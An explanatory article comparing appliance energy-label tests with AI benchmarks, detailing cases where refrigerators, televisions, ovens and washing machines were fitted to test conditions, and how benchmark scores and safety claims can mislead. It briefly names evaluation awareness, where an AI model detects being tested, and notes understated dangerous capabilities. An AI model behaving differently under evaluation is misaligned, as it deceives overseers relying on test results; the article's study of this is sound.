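# Appliance energy-label tests and AI benchmarks: what happens when products are fitted to the test

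## What does an energy label or an AI benchmark score certify?

An energy label gives a household appliance a standard grade so that buyers can compare models by energy use. In the European Union the grades run from A to G. Each grade is based on a *test procedure*, a fixed written method (conditions, settings, load and formula) that laboratories use to measure a product's energy use. AI developers compare their products in a similar way, using *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to rank AI models or support a claim about one of them.

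A maker can improve a test result by building a better product or by fitting the product to the test, and the published figure looks the same either way. Appliance engineers have known this for decades. In *Energy Efficiency Standard Harmonization*, a paper on aligning test methods around the Pacific, Harrington called it well known that manufacturers tend to optimise for a single test point instead of for real use. Whether benchmark scores have the same weakness depends on what each kind of number certifies.

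### How a refrigerator gets its letter

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2019) defines the energy classes for European refrigerators. According to *Closing the ‘Reality Gap’* (2017), by Baton, Scholand and colleagues, the Commission and the member states set the class thresholds, and CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, writes the measurement method under a mandate from the Commission. The manufacturer then tests the product and declares a value. Later, national authorities check a small number of models already on sale, a process called *market surveillance*.

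Manufacturers play a large part in setting the test methods as well as in the testing. *Weighed in the balance* (Brocklehurst, 2025), a paper on fairness in EU appliance policy, reports that the vast majority of participants in European standardisation come from industry. ANEC, which represents consumers on some of the committees, has no vote there.

For a refrigerator the central declared value is annual electricity consumption. The laboratory runs the appliance in a room at 16 °C and again at 32 °C, while the fresh-food compartment holds an average of 4 °C and the freezer −18 °C. It adds the energy of automatic defrosting and takes the mean of the two daily figures:

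annual consumption = 365 × (daily use at 16 °C + daily use at 32 °C) / 2

Small corrections apply to freezers and to some heaters that prevent condensation. The *energy efficiency index* then compares this figure with a reference for an appliance of that size and type:

energy efficiency index = 100 × annual consumption / reference consumption

The reference grows with volume, and colder compartments count for more. The formula multiplies each compartment's volume by (24 − its target temperature) / 20, which is 1.0 for fresh food and 2.1 for a freezer. It also includes allowances for automatic defrosting and built-in installation. A lower index is better.

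The index is therefore relative, and a good letter does not imply a small electricity bill. A companion law, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2019* (2019), lists some of the best models of its time. Among them are a 309-litre refrigerator that uses 70 kWh a year, with an index of 57, and a 150-litre table-top model that uses 71 kWh, with an index of 63. One cools twice the space of the other on the same electricity, and both fall in class C. (The label also prints the kilowatt-hours, so a careful buyer can look past the letter.)

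The same list has a 343-litre fridge-freezer at 146 kWh and an index of 59, which implies a reference of about 247 kWh. With the class limits from the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016*, the scale for an appliance of that build looks like this:

| Class | Index | Annual consumption at a reference of 247 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 41 | up to 101 kWh |
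| B | above 41, up to 51 | 101–126 kWh |
| C | above 51, up to 64 | 126–158 kWh |
| D | above 64, up to 80 | 158–198 kWh |
| E | above 80, up to 100 | 198–247 kWh |
| F | above 100, up to 125 | 247–309 kWh |
| G | above 125 | more than 309 kWh |

Suppose a manufacturer has a model that uses 128 kWh, which gives it an index of 51.7 and puts it in class C. Cutting 2 kWh, under 2%, moves it to B. A rival that starts at 158 kWh and cuts 31 kWh, about a fifth, stays in C. If buyers respond mostly to the letter, the first firm gains far more from its 2 kWh cut than the second does from its 31 kWh cut. A saving as small as 2 kWh could come from better insulation or from a control setting that happens to suit a room at 32 °C.

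Market surveillance is too coarse to detect differences of this size. An authority tests a single unit, and the model passes if measured consumption is no more than 10% above the declared value. If the unit fails, the authority tests three more and applies the same 10% to their average. This margin, the *verification tolerance*, exists because honest measurements of the same product differ, and the law forbids suppliers from using it to lower the values they declare. Still, a fridge-freezer declared at 126 kWh and measured at 138 would pass the laboratory check with a B, although 138 kWh is well inside C.

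An energy label informs buyers about products that may lawfully be sold, while a *minimum efficiency standard* keeps the least efficient products off the market. For ordinary refrigerators, the companion law barred models with an index above 125 from March 2021 and above 100 from March 2024, which emptied class G and then class F of new models. The label and the standard use the same index from the same test, so a better test result can earn a model a better letter or allow it to be sold at all. The United States also uses one procedure both to check compliance with the national standards and to produce the running cost printed on the EnergyGuide label, according to the Department of Energy's *Test Procedure Development and Revision*.

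### What a test procedure gives up

Meier and Hill (1997), in *Energy test procedures for appliances*, described the ideal procedure as one that reflects actual usage without any loss of reliability or cost-effectiveness. These goals contradict each other, they argued, so "every test procedure is a compromise". Meier's later chapter *Energy Testing for Appliances*, in a guidebook led by Wiel and McMahon, spells the ideal out as six goals. A good procedure should

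- reflect typical conditions of use;
- give repeatable, accurate results;
- reflect the relative performance of different designs;
- cover a wide range of models;
- allow comparison with results from other procedures;
- cost little to perform.

The hardest conflict is between the top two, consistent results and representativeness. Consistency includes *repeatability*, which means getting the same result again in the same laboratory, and *reproducibility*, which means getting it in a different one. *Representativeness* is how closely the test resembles the conditions in which people use the product. Homes vary in temperature, habits and load, and the more of this variation a procedure includes, the harder its results are to repeat. Most procedures for room air conditioners, for example, measure them at steady output and one outdoor temperature. This is quick and reliable, but in practice the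 machines run mostly at part load or in hotter weather. Cost also discourages more representative tests. When Meier wrote the chapter, one laboratory charged about $2,000 to put a single refrigerator through the American test, and each extra temperature requires another run.

When repeatability conflicts with representing field use, repeatability usually takes priority. Harrington considered it the most important quality of any procedure that supports regulation, because a regulator cannot act against a manufacturer on a result that another laboratory fails to reproduce. NIST, the American measurement institute, ranks the two goals the same way in its slides on refrigerator testing, where results "must be repeatable and reproducible", while an "ideal" measurement would give results representative of field use.

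The standard example is the closed refrigerator door. People open refrigerators many times a day and put warm food in them. Most test procedures instead keep the door shut and heat the room, which makes the compressor work harder in a way the laboratory can control. *Bringing the home in the lab* (Spiliotopoulos, Stamminger and Siderius, 2017) describes the European test of the time, run at 25 °C, as a substitute for a kitchen at 20 °C plus door openings and food. The current test uses two room temperatures that average 24 °C. This substitution can overstate consumption. In a comparison of refrigerator procedures published by CLASP (2021), an organisation that works on appliance efficiency, the closed-door, hot-room tests gave up to 25% more consumption than measurements in homes.

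An error that is the same for every model does little harm to a buyer choosing between them, but an error that changes their ranking matters more. According to Meier's chapter, a ranking by tested consumption should at a minimum correspond reasonably closely to a ranking by consumption in the field, but hardly anyone had checked. The two rankings may differ for refrigerators, because a warm room adds a steady load, an open door adds a sudden one, and controls may handle the two differently. When Baton and colleagues opened the doors during tests, four models used significantly more energy, and one of them continued to do so for over 24 hours. They tested only one unit of each model, so the result suggests a problem with the test method but doesn't show how common it is on the market.

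Japan, by contrast, included door openings in its test procedure. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Recent Research in the Building Energy Analysis Group* (1997) reports that the listed energy use of Japan's refrigerators rose by 40% when the country adopted a new refrigerator test. A declared energy consumption is meaningful only as a product's result under a particular test procedure.

*Circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling regulation and standards* (Graulich, Rüdenauer and colleagues, 2021) describes the test sequence in the 2016 European standard for washing machines: three runs with a full drum at 60 °C, two with a half-full drum at 60 °C, and two with a half-full drum at 40 °C. The laundry is a standard load, with strips of artificially soiled cloth in place of real dirt. These details let different laboratories get the same result, but they also make the test easier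 to target, because a designer knows exactly which two fillings of the drum will count. Graulich and colleagues note that an unrepresentative test is not in itself circumvention, which means making a product behave differently under test, but they add that very specific conditions raise the risk of it.

### What goes into a benchmark score

An AI benchmark has some of the same parts. An *item* is one task, such as a multiple-choice question in law, a bug report from a real software project, or a request for help with a crime. The *scoring rule* turns the model's response into a mark. For a multiple-choice question, a program compares the chosen letter with a key; for a bug, it runs the project's own tests on the repaired code; for an open-ended answer, a person or another model assigns the grade. The *scaffold* is the prompts, tools and other software used to run the model on the test. It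 determines whether the model can run code or search the web, how long it can work, and whether it can try again after an error. The *reported score* is usually the percentage of items that the model passes, on one attempt or averaged over several. Some reports count an item as passed if any of several attempts succeeds, which gives the same model a higher score.

A benchmark score describes a model run in a particular scaffold with a given allowance of effort, much as a refrigerator's measured consumption describes a cabinet in a room at a given temperature. Appliance law sets that temperature, but an AI developer commonly chooses which benchmarks to report, and often the scaffold and the number of attempts too. No law sorts the results into classes like the A–G energy classes. There is usually no equivalent of the reference consumption either, so a score of 80% means little until the reader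 knows how other models, or people, score on the same items.

Developers use benchmark scores to support two kinds of claim. A *capability claim* is that a model can do something, such as repair software. Success on the task is direct evidence for it, provided that the model did not already have the answer. A *safety claim* is that a model will not or cannot do something harmful, and the evidence for it is that no harmful behavior appeared in testing. If a model behaves well on all of 1,000 test items, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence) still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. Even that bound holds only if the test items are a fair sample of what users will ask, so safety claims depend much more on representative test items than capability claims do.

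Whether a developer prefers a high or low score also depends on the test. A high score is better for programming, but a low one is more convenient on a test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon. A weak scaffold understates the model's ability on either test. The developer loses a selling point if the test is of programming, but on the weapons test the understated score makes the model look safer than it is.

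It also matters who relies on the score. In a launch announcement, a benchmark score works like an energy label in a shop. It helps customers choose, and a customer it misleads can try another model. In a release decision, it works more like the minimum standard. Several developers have safety policies that call for stronger safeguards before release if a model's result passes a set threshold, and regulators may look at the same results. These thresholds raise the same boundary problem as the letter grades in the refrigerator table, but with higher stakes.

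### Splitting a change in score

When a new product or model scores better than the old one, the difference has three possible sources:

change in score = improvement that carries over to use + test-only gain + noise

An improvement here means a change for the better, such as a fall in kilowatt-hours, a rise in correct answers or a drop in harmful responses. The *test-only gain* is the part of the improvement that shrinks or vanishes when the test conditions change slightly or the product goes into ordinary use. In a 1998 passage that Harrington quotes, Meier predicted that microcontrollers would bring much of the future saving in appliances and that some of the savings would be "fake", present only in the test procedure.

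An engineer can produce a test-only gain unintentionally by tuning a compressor against the official test because that is the test in the laboratory. A test whose results are off by the same proportion for every product doesn't create test-only gains. If the closed-door test overstates every refrigerator's performance by 25%, a model that improves by 14% in the laboratory still improves by 14% in the kitchen.

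Each term needs different evidence. Noise is the easiest to measure, by repeating the test on the same product, then in another laboratory or, for AI, with fresh random sampling, and seeing how far the results spread. Noise in a benchmark score also depends on the number of items. A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from the choice of items alone, so a one-point lead over a rival may be due to chance.

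To find a test-only gain, testers have to change something about the test that should not matter. For an appliance, they run a *modified test*, which is the standard procedure with one suspect condition slightly altered, such as a drum filled to 60% of capacity instead of 100%. For a model, they can write new items of the same kind and difficulty or reword the old ones. They also have to run the modified test on the previous version of the appliance or model, since the new conditions may simply be harder. The estimated test-only gain is the gain on the standard test minus the gain on the modified one.

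Suppose a model scores 80% on a public benchmark where its predecessor scored 70%, and the two score 74% and 68% on 500 new items. The gain shrinks from ten points to six, which suggests a test-only gain of four points. But if the public set also has 500 items and the four scores are independent, the standard error of that estimate is about four points, so the data are also consistent with no test-only gain. (The standard error will be somewhat smaller in practice, because both models answer the same items.) Refrigerator tests have a similar problem. Graulich and colleagues treated a shift between standard and modified results as significant only when it exceeded the verification tolerance, and they acknowledged that nobody had shown their modified tests to be repeatable or directly comparable with the standard ones.

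A modified test can expose only the kind of fitting that its designer suspected. Testing a washing machine at 60% load can reveal that it was tuned to full and half loads, but not that it was tuned to the standard detergent. Showing that an improvement carries over to ordinary use therefore requires evidence from that use, such as meter readings from refrigerators in kitchens or records of whether a model's code repairs held up in the projects that adopted them. Such evidence is slow and expensive to gather, and improper use or installation can hide a real improvement.

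## How have appliances behaved differently under test conditions?

Some appliances switch to a different mode when their sensors detect laboratory conditions, which improves their results only in the test. The usual refrigerator test is easy to detect because the door stays closed in a warm room for days, which seldom happens in a kitchen. Electronic refrigerators usually already have a thermometer and a door switch, so a manufacturer may need to add only a few lines of software to exploit the test.

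### From a sensor reading to a better result

Computers control most mid-range and expensive refrigerators. They monitor the room, the compartments, the door and the build-up of frost, and adjust the compressor and heaters to match. According to NEEA's *Refrigerator Policy and Test Procedures* (2025), a report from an energy-efficiency alliance in the American Northwest, such computers have little difficulty determining when a refrigerator is under test, particularly if the procedure is simple and constant. (AI researchers call the same ability in a model *evaluation awareness*.)

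A refrigerator can use a sensor or timer to detect conditions typical of a test, such as a 32 °C room and a door that has stayed shut for several hours. Its controller then changes mode and may turn off the heaters that prevent condensation, postpone the next defrost or lengthen the compressor's cycles. Measured consumption falls and stays low until someone opens the door or the room cools. NEEA describes one supplier's refrigerators that turned off heaters and other auxiliaries when the door stayed shut and the room was between 88 and 92 °F (31–33 °C), a range that includes the American test temperature of 90 °F. The heaters stayed on in all other conditions.

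In the 1990s the Australian test method for refrigerators counted compartment temperatures only during the three hours before a defrost. Several suppliers used electronic controls to let the compartments run warm for most of the test and cool them for those three hours. A warmer compartment takes in less heat, so the refrigerator uses less energy. In a 32 °C room, for example, holding a compartment at 8 °C instead of 4 °C reduces the temperature difference from 28 degrees to 24, and the heat flow by about a seventh. These refrigerators did not behave this way in cooler rooms or when someone opened the door. The practice ended only when the rules required laboratories to average the temperature over the whole defrost cycle.

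Alan Meier, who had predicted the "fake" savings, later explained in a set of slides, *Compliance and Testing*, that tests were vulnerable because software had a growing influence on an appliance's performance, while most tests measured only the hardware. A mechanical thermostat responds to little besides temperature, but a programmable controller can combine temperature, time and door openings in any rule its designer chooses, and copying that rule into every unit costs almost nothing.

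Meier's first example was a Cadillac car whose computer was programmed to recognise the conditions of an emissions test and switch off the emission control device outside them. The US Environmental Protection Agency imposed a fine that Meier put at $40 million. Makers of diesel truck engines used the same strategy a few years later, at a cost of $1 billion. Volkswagen did much the same in diesel cars from 2009 to 2015. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (2017) describes how an international team found the code after a year-long investigation. The code let the car's computer detect an emissions test and then activate the systems that reduce pollution.

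According to Meier's slides, governments almost never verified appliance manufacturers' energy claims themselves. They relied on information from rival firms and consumer groups, and usually settled cases privately. A consumer group uncovered one of the best-documented refrigerator cases.

### The LG refrigerators in Australia

In 2007 and 2009 LG applied for Australian energy labels for three refrigerator models. CyberShack's *LG To Compensate Consumers* reports that all three had a "storage mode" that started after the door had stayed shut for a sustained period. LG left this mode on during the label tests, which gave a result of 738 kWh a year. LG used that figure to market the refrigerators.

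The Australian consumer organisation Choice found the discrepancy in early 2010 during routine product reviews, according to its account, *LG fridges*. It had tested one of the models jointly with its New Zealand counterpart, Consumer NZ. According to Consumer NZ's *LG fridge claims misleading* (2010), the mode started when the room was between 22 and 34 °C and nobody had opened the door for some time, and also after a defrost. It let the compressor stay off for longer, so the temperature inside fluctuated widely, and Consumer NZ warned that food could reach unsafe temperatures.

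With the mode bypassed, the refrigerator used 876 kWh a year, compared with 738 kWh with the mode on. Consumer NZ put the saving from the mode at 19%, but a drop from 876 to 738 kWh is 16%. The 19% may instead be the increase from 738 to 876 kWh. Consumer NZ added that at 876 kWh the model would not meet the minimum efficiency standard, so shops should not have been selling it.

LG later ran its own tests with storage mode disabled and measured 820 kWh, 11% above the declared value. The mode can't explain the remaining 56 kWh difference between LG's figure and Choice's, because it was off in both sets of tests. The cause is unclear, but differences between units or laboratories could account for it, since the gap is 7% and the European verification tolerance is 10%. LG may also have tested a different one of the three models.

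LG offered buyers a rebate of 331.20 Australian dollars. Consumer Reports' *Choice magazine finds energy-use issues with some LG refrigerators* (2010) quotes Choice's explanation that this covered the cost of the extra electricity over 12 years at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That works out at 138 kWh a year, the difference between 876 and 738. LG's own figure of 820 kWh would have given $196.80, so the company appears to have based the rebate on Choice's measurement. Dynamic Business, an Australian business magazine, reported that LG added the option of a full refund or a replacement after some in the media called the offer inadequate. By then, 214 of the 1,259 buyers had accepted the rebate. The trade journalist Algar later reported that the $331.20 applied to refrigerators with the 2009 label, while owners of those with the 2007 label could claim $295.

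Australia's competition authority, the ACCC, investigated whether LG had misled the public about the refrigerators' consumption. It was also concerned that LG's compliance systems had failed to detect the problem. The case ended in a court-enforceable undertaking, in which LG agreed to

- keep its compensation offers open until at least 30 November 2010;
- disable any energy-saving feature during testing;
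- test at least one model from each refrigerator family;
- test at least ten television models a year;
- test each new family of washing machines, dryers and dishwashers before sale;
- upgrade its compliance programme.

The promise to disable energy-saving features closed the loophole, but it also meant that LG got no credit for features that saved energy in homes. Storage mode saved energy during tests, but Choice acknowledged that it also did so in homes when the owners were away on holiday.

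LG denied deliberately breaking the law. Its Australian marketing director, David Brand, told the national broadcaster that the company was investigating in Australia and Korea to learn what had gone wrong, according to Dynamic Business. When the undertaking became public, LG acknowledged that buyers might not have been able to compare its refrigerators accurately, but it did not admit designing the mode for the test.

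### Televisions and the ten-minute clip

Laboratories measure a television's energy use by playing a standard ten-minute video and recording the power the set draws. CLASP's *STEP Report* (2021) dates the clip to 2007. When CLASP's team played a modern clip in a higher-quality format instead, one model used twice as much power. The old clip also has much shorter scenes than ordinary sports, drama or news.

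Almost all Samsung and LG televisions had *motion-detection dimming*, according to *Are Leading TV Manufacturers Exploiting Weaknesses in the Federal Energy-Use Test*, a September 2016 summary of tests by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The feature dims the backlight or briefly turns it off when the picture contains rapid motion and frequent scene changes. The test clip has frequent cuts throughout, so the backlight stays low and the measured power falls.

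NRDC had first noticed the effect in 2015, when the power of some large televisions dropped within the first minute of the clip and stayed down. That October, Smith (2015) relayed a *Guardian* report that independent laboratory tests had found similar behaviour in Europe. According to NRDC's *Does VW "Cheatergate" Testing Issue Apply to Some of Our Televisions, Too?*, Samsung strongly denied that its version of the feature, "motion lighting", was meant to cheat the test.

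For the 2016 study, NRDC and the consultancy Ecos Research tested two Samsung televisions, one LG and one Vizio in a laboratory. All four were recent models of 55 inches or more. The testers played the official clip, a second clip closer to ordinary viewing, and films in high dynamic range, a format with brighter highlights and stronger contrast. The sets used more energy with the ordinary clip than with the official one. The newest ultra-high-definition sets used about 30–50% more energy with high-dynamic-range films than with conventional ones, and the official clip contained no high-dynamic-range footage.

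The researchers also visited shops and changed the picture setting on 21 models from six manufacturers. On Samsung, LG and Vizio sets, changing the main picture setting disabled energy-saving features with little or no warning, which could raise consumption by 50–100% or more. The other three manufacturers' sets kept these features on, so disabling them was a design choice. The official test missed the increase because laboratories following the procedure had no reason to change the picture setting. The sets therefore didn't need to detect the test to use less energy during it.

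NRDC estimated that owners of recently bought televisions could pay an extra $1.2 billion for electricity over the sets' ten-year lives. The estimate covers both the dimming and the disabled features, so it does not show how much of the extra cost came from the response to the clip. It also extrapolates to the whole country from laboratory measurements of only four sets. However, NRDC showed its results to all three companies, and none disputed the measurements or claimed that the problem affected only some models.

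LG disputed the accusation. According to *LG Takes Exception to TV Energy Report*, an account by the trade association MESA, a company spokesman insisted that LG had followed "both the letter and spirit" of the test. He argued that there was no consensus on what normal viewing is, and that LG's own "normal viewing" clip gave significantly different results from NRDC's. He agreed that the industry needed a new clip, but pointed out that the law still required the old one.

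LG's argument casts doubt on the size of the gap that NRDC found, because if two reasonable selections of ordinary television give different results, neither gives the true consumption. But the argument doesn't explain why the official clip triggers dimming almost continuously, and it doesn't defend the picture settings, where the problem doesn't depend on the clip. NRDC also weakened its own case by reporting that some commercials and music videos set off the dimming, which means the feature saves at least some energy in homes.

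### An oven, a backlight and a clock

The Volkswagen scandal led the European Union to fund ANTICSS, a project that ran from 2018 to 2021 and looked for similar manipulation in appliances. It tested 24 models, many of them chosen because someone had reported suspicious behaviour. The project's final report, Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021), counts six with some kind of circumvention. The project separated circumvention from a *jeopardy effect*, in which a product gets a favourable test result through a weakness in the rules without clearly circumventing them. In three of its cases, the product changed its own behaviour, and the project had difficulty deciding which of the two categories applied.

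The European oven test uses a wet brick in place of a piece of beef. The laboratory heats the brick until the temperature at its centre has risen by a set amount, and records the energy used. It then opens the door, removes the brick and checks whether the empty oven holds its set temperature. Graulich and colleagues describe an oven that passed both parts in its ECO mode, even though the centre of the oven stayed near 190 °C for only about 20 minutes of the 54-minute energy measurement. The temperature there then fell to 89 °C, but the brick still reached its target. After someone opened the door to remove the brick, the oven heated up again and held a stable temperature for the second measurement.

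Either opening the door or a preset time could have triggered the reheating. The same oven held its temperature in fan-assisted mode, and so did a second model in ECO mode. Graulich and colleagues classed the function as a jeopardy effect because it ran during the first hour of every ECO programme, in homes as well as in laboratories. They called the tested oven "borderline to circumvention". The falling temperature might save energy for a cook roasting meat, but someone baking a dish that needs a steady 190 °C would get a cooler oven than the temperature they had set.

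The television case reproduced NRDC's finding in a European model. The set drew about 95 W at the start of the ten-minute test clip. Its power then fell in steps to about 85 W after 100 seconds and stayed there until the end. Two other models showed no such drop. The manufacturer said the function responded to any fast-moving content, such as sport. The test laboratory replied that, in its experience, broadcasts never contain pictures that move as fast as those in the clip. ANTICSS could not settle the disagreement.

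The refrigerator had a digital clock on its control display. Opening the door turned the clock on, and it switched off after the door had stayed closed for 24 hours. The owner could disable the automatic switch-off but could not shorten the delay or turn off the display by hand. The clock therefore stayed on in a household that opened the refrigerator every day but stayed off in the standard test, where nobody opened the door.

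ANTICSS measured the display's power at 2.1 W and assumed that the household was away for 20 days a year, which leaves 345 days with the clock on:

extra consumption = 2.1 W × 24 hours × 345 days ≈ 17 kWh

Adding this to the 169 kWh from the standard test gives about 186 kWh, an increase of 10.3%. The energy efficiency index rises in the same proportion, from 20.3 to 22.4, because the refrigerator's size, and so its reference consumption, does not change. The label then used the older scale, on which the top class, A+++, ended at an index of 22. The clock therefore lowered the refrigerator's class from A+++ to A++.

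This result depends only weakly on the assumed pattern of use. The model could have used about 14 kWh more before it left the top class, so the household would have to be away for roughly twelve weeks a year to bring the index back to 22. Graulich and colleagues again called the function a jeopardy effect and the model borderline, because the display does turn off when people go on holiday.

### Saving, quirk or trick

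Volkswagen at first blamed "technical issues" and unexpected conditions of use, according to Techdirt's *VW Accused Of Using Software To Fool Emissions Tests*. After further tests, it admitted that it had designed and installed software to detect emissions testing, so its intent is clear. In the appliance cases, LG and Samsung denied any intent to cheat. Investigators could observe what the products did, but they had no internal documents showing why the engineers had built them that way.

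This gap in the evidence is a serious problem under definitions of circumvention that depend on intent. ANTICSS defined circumvention as altering a product's behaviour in the test in order to get a better result, and the European legal ban has similar wording about the manufacturer's aim. The international refrigerator standard, as quoted by NEEA, instead defines a circumvention device as any control, software or part that alters the appliance during a test and makes the measurements unrepresentative of normal use "under comparable conditions". An investigator applying this definition has to show what the device does, but not what anyone intended. Similarly, the ACCC's concerns about LG were about whether the advertised consumption was true, so the authority did not need to establish why the storage mode existed.

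Even the effect can be hard to judge when a control is supposed to adapt to its conditions. Refrigerators use a heater to melt the frost on their cooling coils. Older models do this after the compressor has run for a fixed number of hours, while newer controllers wait until they estimate that enough frost has built up. A refrigerator in a laboratory collects little frost because it holds no moist food, the air is dry and the door stays closed, so a good controller will wait longer. NEEA reports that adaptive controllers sometimes went more than 80 hours between defrosts in the laboratory, compared with 15 to 30 hours in homes. If defrosting once a day takes a tenth of a refrigerator's energy, stretching the interval to 80 hours saves about 7% of the total, even when the controller is working as intended.

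NEEA varies the amount of frost to distinguish genuine defrost controllers from those fitted to the test. A genuine controller gradually shortens the interval between defrosts as frost builds up, while a suspect one keeps the interval very long when the door is shut and cuts it sharply at the first few openings. NEEA warns that writing such checks into a standard would be dangerous because software engineers would then design around them.

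There is no obvious household reason for heaters to turn off only between 88 and 92 °F, a narrow band around the official test temperature. LG's range of 22 to 34 °C is wider and includes the temperature of many kitchens, so storage mode probably also ran in homes overnight and during holidays. But the test kept the door shut throughout, so it counted the mode's saving as if the mode ran all year. On LG's own figures, a household in which the mode ran a third of the time would use about 793 kWh a year, which is less than the 820 it would use without the mode but well above the declared 738.

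A similar argument applies to the refrigerator clock. If the designers had mainly wanted to save energy, they could have chosen a delay of ten minutes, which would have saved far more in daily use than one of 24 hours. The long delay brings the full benefit in the laboratory and almost none at home. This suggests that the designers had the test in mind, but it doesn't prove it, because they may have thought that buyers wanted to see the time.

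Manufacturers can also exploit an ambiguous instruction while believing, or claiming to believe, that they are following it. In the United States, the test procedure for refrigerators with ice makers required laboratories to disable the ice maker, and LG got into a dispute over what else could be off. When the two sides reached an agreement in 2008, the Department of Energy described LG's earlier results as based on "a common approach in interpreting" the procedure. NEEA, by contrast, lists a major manufacturer's switching off of auxiliaries in this test as an example of possible circumvention. (NEEA also links the Australian undertaking to ice makers, but the Australian accounts describe only storage mode.) The government removed the Energy Star efficiency mark from 20 LG-made models, and a federal court upheld the decision in January 2010, according to Consumer Reports.

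A label can also be wrong when an appliance has no special test mode. The ACCC's *LG compensates consumers over misleading energy ratings* records an earlier Australian case in which LG sold more than 15,000 air conditioners that were less efficient than labelled. Without results from a modified test, a large gap between labelled and measured efficiency is therefore weak evidence that an appliance detects testing.

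The ANTICSS television had a suspicious function that did not improve its energy label. Graulich and colleagues found that the manufacturer had declared consumption 23% higher than the standard test measured, which put the set in class A instead of A+. Even at a constant 95 W, about 12% above the dimmed level, the set would have stayed within its declared value. The manufacturer explained the difference as a safety margin for variation between units, so that every set would pass an official check as class A. ANTICSS did not classify the model as a case of circumvention, but warned that other models could use the same function to get a better label.

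## How can a product be fitted to the test without detecting it?

A product can get a flattering result without any sensor or software that recognises a laboratory. According to the overview in Oeko-Institut's final report, ANTICSS found some kind of circumvention in six models. Three of them, a dishwasher and two ovens, did nothing unusual during the test, and their results improved because technicians had to remove items from them beforehand. It is unclear whether a fourth model, a washing machine, reacted to the test load.

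The European ban on circumvention doesn't clearly cover such products. The wording Graulich and colleagues quote from the 2019 regulations applies to products designed to detect a test and automatically alter their performance. A dishwasher doesn't need to detect a test for a technician to remove one of its racks. ANTICSS therefore used a broader definition, which includes writing special test instructions and setting up a product in advance to do well.

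### Tuning at the test points

The 2016 European test used full loads of 10 kg and half loads of 5 kg for a washing machine with a capacity of 10 kg. ANTICSS repeated the tests on one such machine with 6 kg instead of the full load and 3 kg instead of the half load. Because the results looked odd, the project added runs at 4, 6.5 and 8 kg in the 60 °C programme. The right-hand column below shows what the machine would have used if its consumption followed a straight line through the two official test points.

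| Load | Measured energy per wash at 60 °C | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 0.67 kWh | 0.45 kWh |
| 4 kg | 0.63 kWh | 0.50 kWh |
| 5 kg (official half load) | 0.55 kWh | 0.55 kWh |
| 6 kg | 0.95 kWh | 0.60 kWh |
| 6.5 kg | 0.92 kWh | 0.63 kWh |
| 8 kg | 0.88 kWh | 0.71 kWh |
| 10 kg (official full load) | 0.81 kWh | 0.81 kWh |

Adding one kilogram to the half load raised consumption by 73%, and a 6 kg wash used more energy than a 10 kg wash. Over the five unofficial loads, the machine averaged 0.81 kWh, 40% more than the 0.58 kWh on the straight line. ANTICSS acknowledged that the line is a simplification, since a washing machine's energy use doesn't rise in exact proportion to its load. But one would still expect more laundry to need more energy. This machine's consumption fell as the load grew from 3 to 5 kg, jumped at 6 kg, and then fell again up to 10 kg.

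Graulich and colleagues offered two explanations. The machine might run economically whenever the load is roughly half or full, in which case owners also benefit and the model is only a borderline case of circumvention. Or it might weigh the laundry and save energy only when the weight exactly matches the official test load, which would be circumvention.

The measurements are too far apart to settle this. The nearest loads to 5 kg were 4 and 6 kg, and the nearest to 10 kg was 8 kg. A machine that used 0.55 kWh for anything between 4.8 and 5.5 kg would have produced the same table as one that did so only at 5.0 kg. Finding a load sensor wouldn't have helped much either, since a washing machine can legitimately estimate its load to decide how much water to take in.

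The figures for large loads slightly support the milder explanation. Consumption fell gradually from 0.95 kWh at 6 kg to 0.81 kWh at 10 kg, so the savings were not limited to an exact full load. The jump between 5 and 6 kg might mean that the controller has one version of the programme for small loads and another for large ones, but that would not explain why consumption also fell within each range. Runs at 5.2 and 9.5 kg would have helped, as would a run with 5 kg of ordinary clothes instead of the standard test laundry. ANTICSS classed the case as a jeopardy effect and the machine as borderline. The two other washing machines it tested did not show the pattern.

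A designer can also save energy on something the test doesn't check. *Approaches to address circumvention of ecodesign and energy label requirements*, a discussion paper by Tait and Spiliotopoulos for the environmental group ECOS, mentions washing machines whose 60 °C programme stays far below 60 °C. Authorities could not prosecute because the regulation did not require the machine to reach the stated temperature. Heating ten litres of water from 15 to 60 °C takes about 0.52 kWh, and stopping at 45 °C saves a third of that.

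A designer could also use the fixed number of test runs. A washing machine could be economical for its first few dozen washes and then switch to a faster, less economical programme that owners like better. It would only have to count its washes, because a laboratory finishes after a handful of runs while a household does hundreds. ANTICSS included this possibility in its definition of circumvention but did not test for it.

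### Special instructions for laboratories

The European dishwasher standard required laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions on installation and use. These instructions can be necessary for safety or repeatable results, but they also give the manufacturer some control over the machine's state during the test.

One dishwasher that ANTICSS tested came with a third rack and a one-piece cutlery basket. The manufacturer gave laboratories, but not buyers, instructions to take out the rack, split the basket in two and put the halves in different places. The machine then held 16 place settings (standard sets of dishes and cutlery for one person), compared with 12 when the laboratory left everything as delivered.

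| | Prepared for the laboratory | As delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Place settings | 16 | 12 |
| Energy per place setting | 47.2 Wh | 60.9 Wh |
| Water per place setting | 0.68 litres | 0.91 litres |
| Energy per wash | 755 Wh | 731 Wh |
| Water per wash | 10.9 litres | 10.9 litres |

The preparation increased the number of place settings by which the laboratory divides the dishwasher's energy and water use, but it did not reduce the amount used per wash. According to the official test, a family that dirties 48 place settings a week would need three washes and 2.3 kWh. With the machine as it arrived, the family would need four washes and 2.9 kWh, or 29% more energy.

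Removing the rack didn't change the energy class, which was A+++ either way. But European labels also show the number of place settings, so a buyer comparing models would have seen a 16-setting machine. The manufacturer could therefore sell the machine with a convenient third rack while advertising a capacity available only without it. Owners could remove the rack too, but the user manual didn't suggest it. ANTICSS classed this model as circumvention because only laboratories received the instructions.

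The project investigated three similar suspicions: a separate bowl that only laboratories received with a dishwasher, a special preparatory cycle for dishwashers, and a prescribed series of preparatory cycles for tumble dryers. It checked one model for each and found no circumvention.

### Measuring a bigger oven

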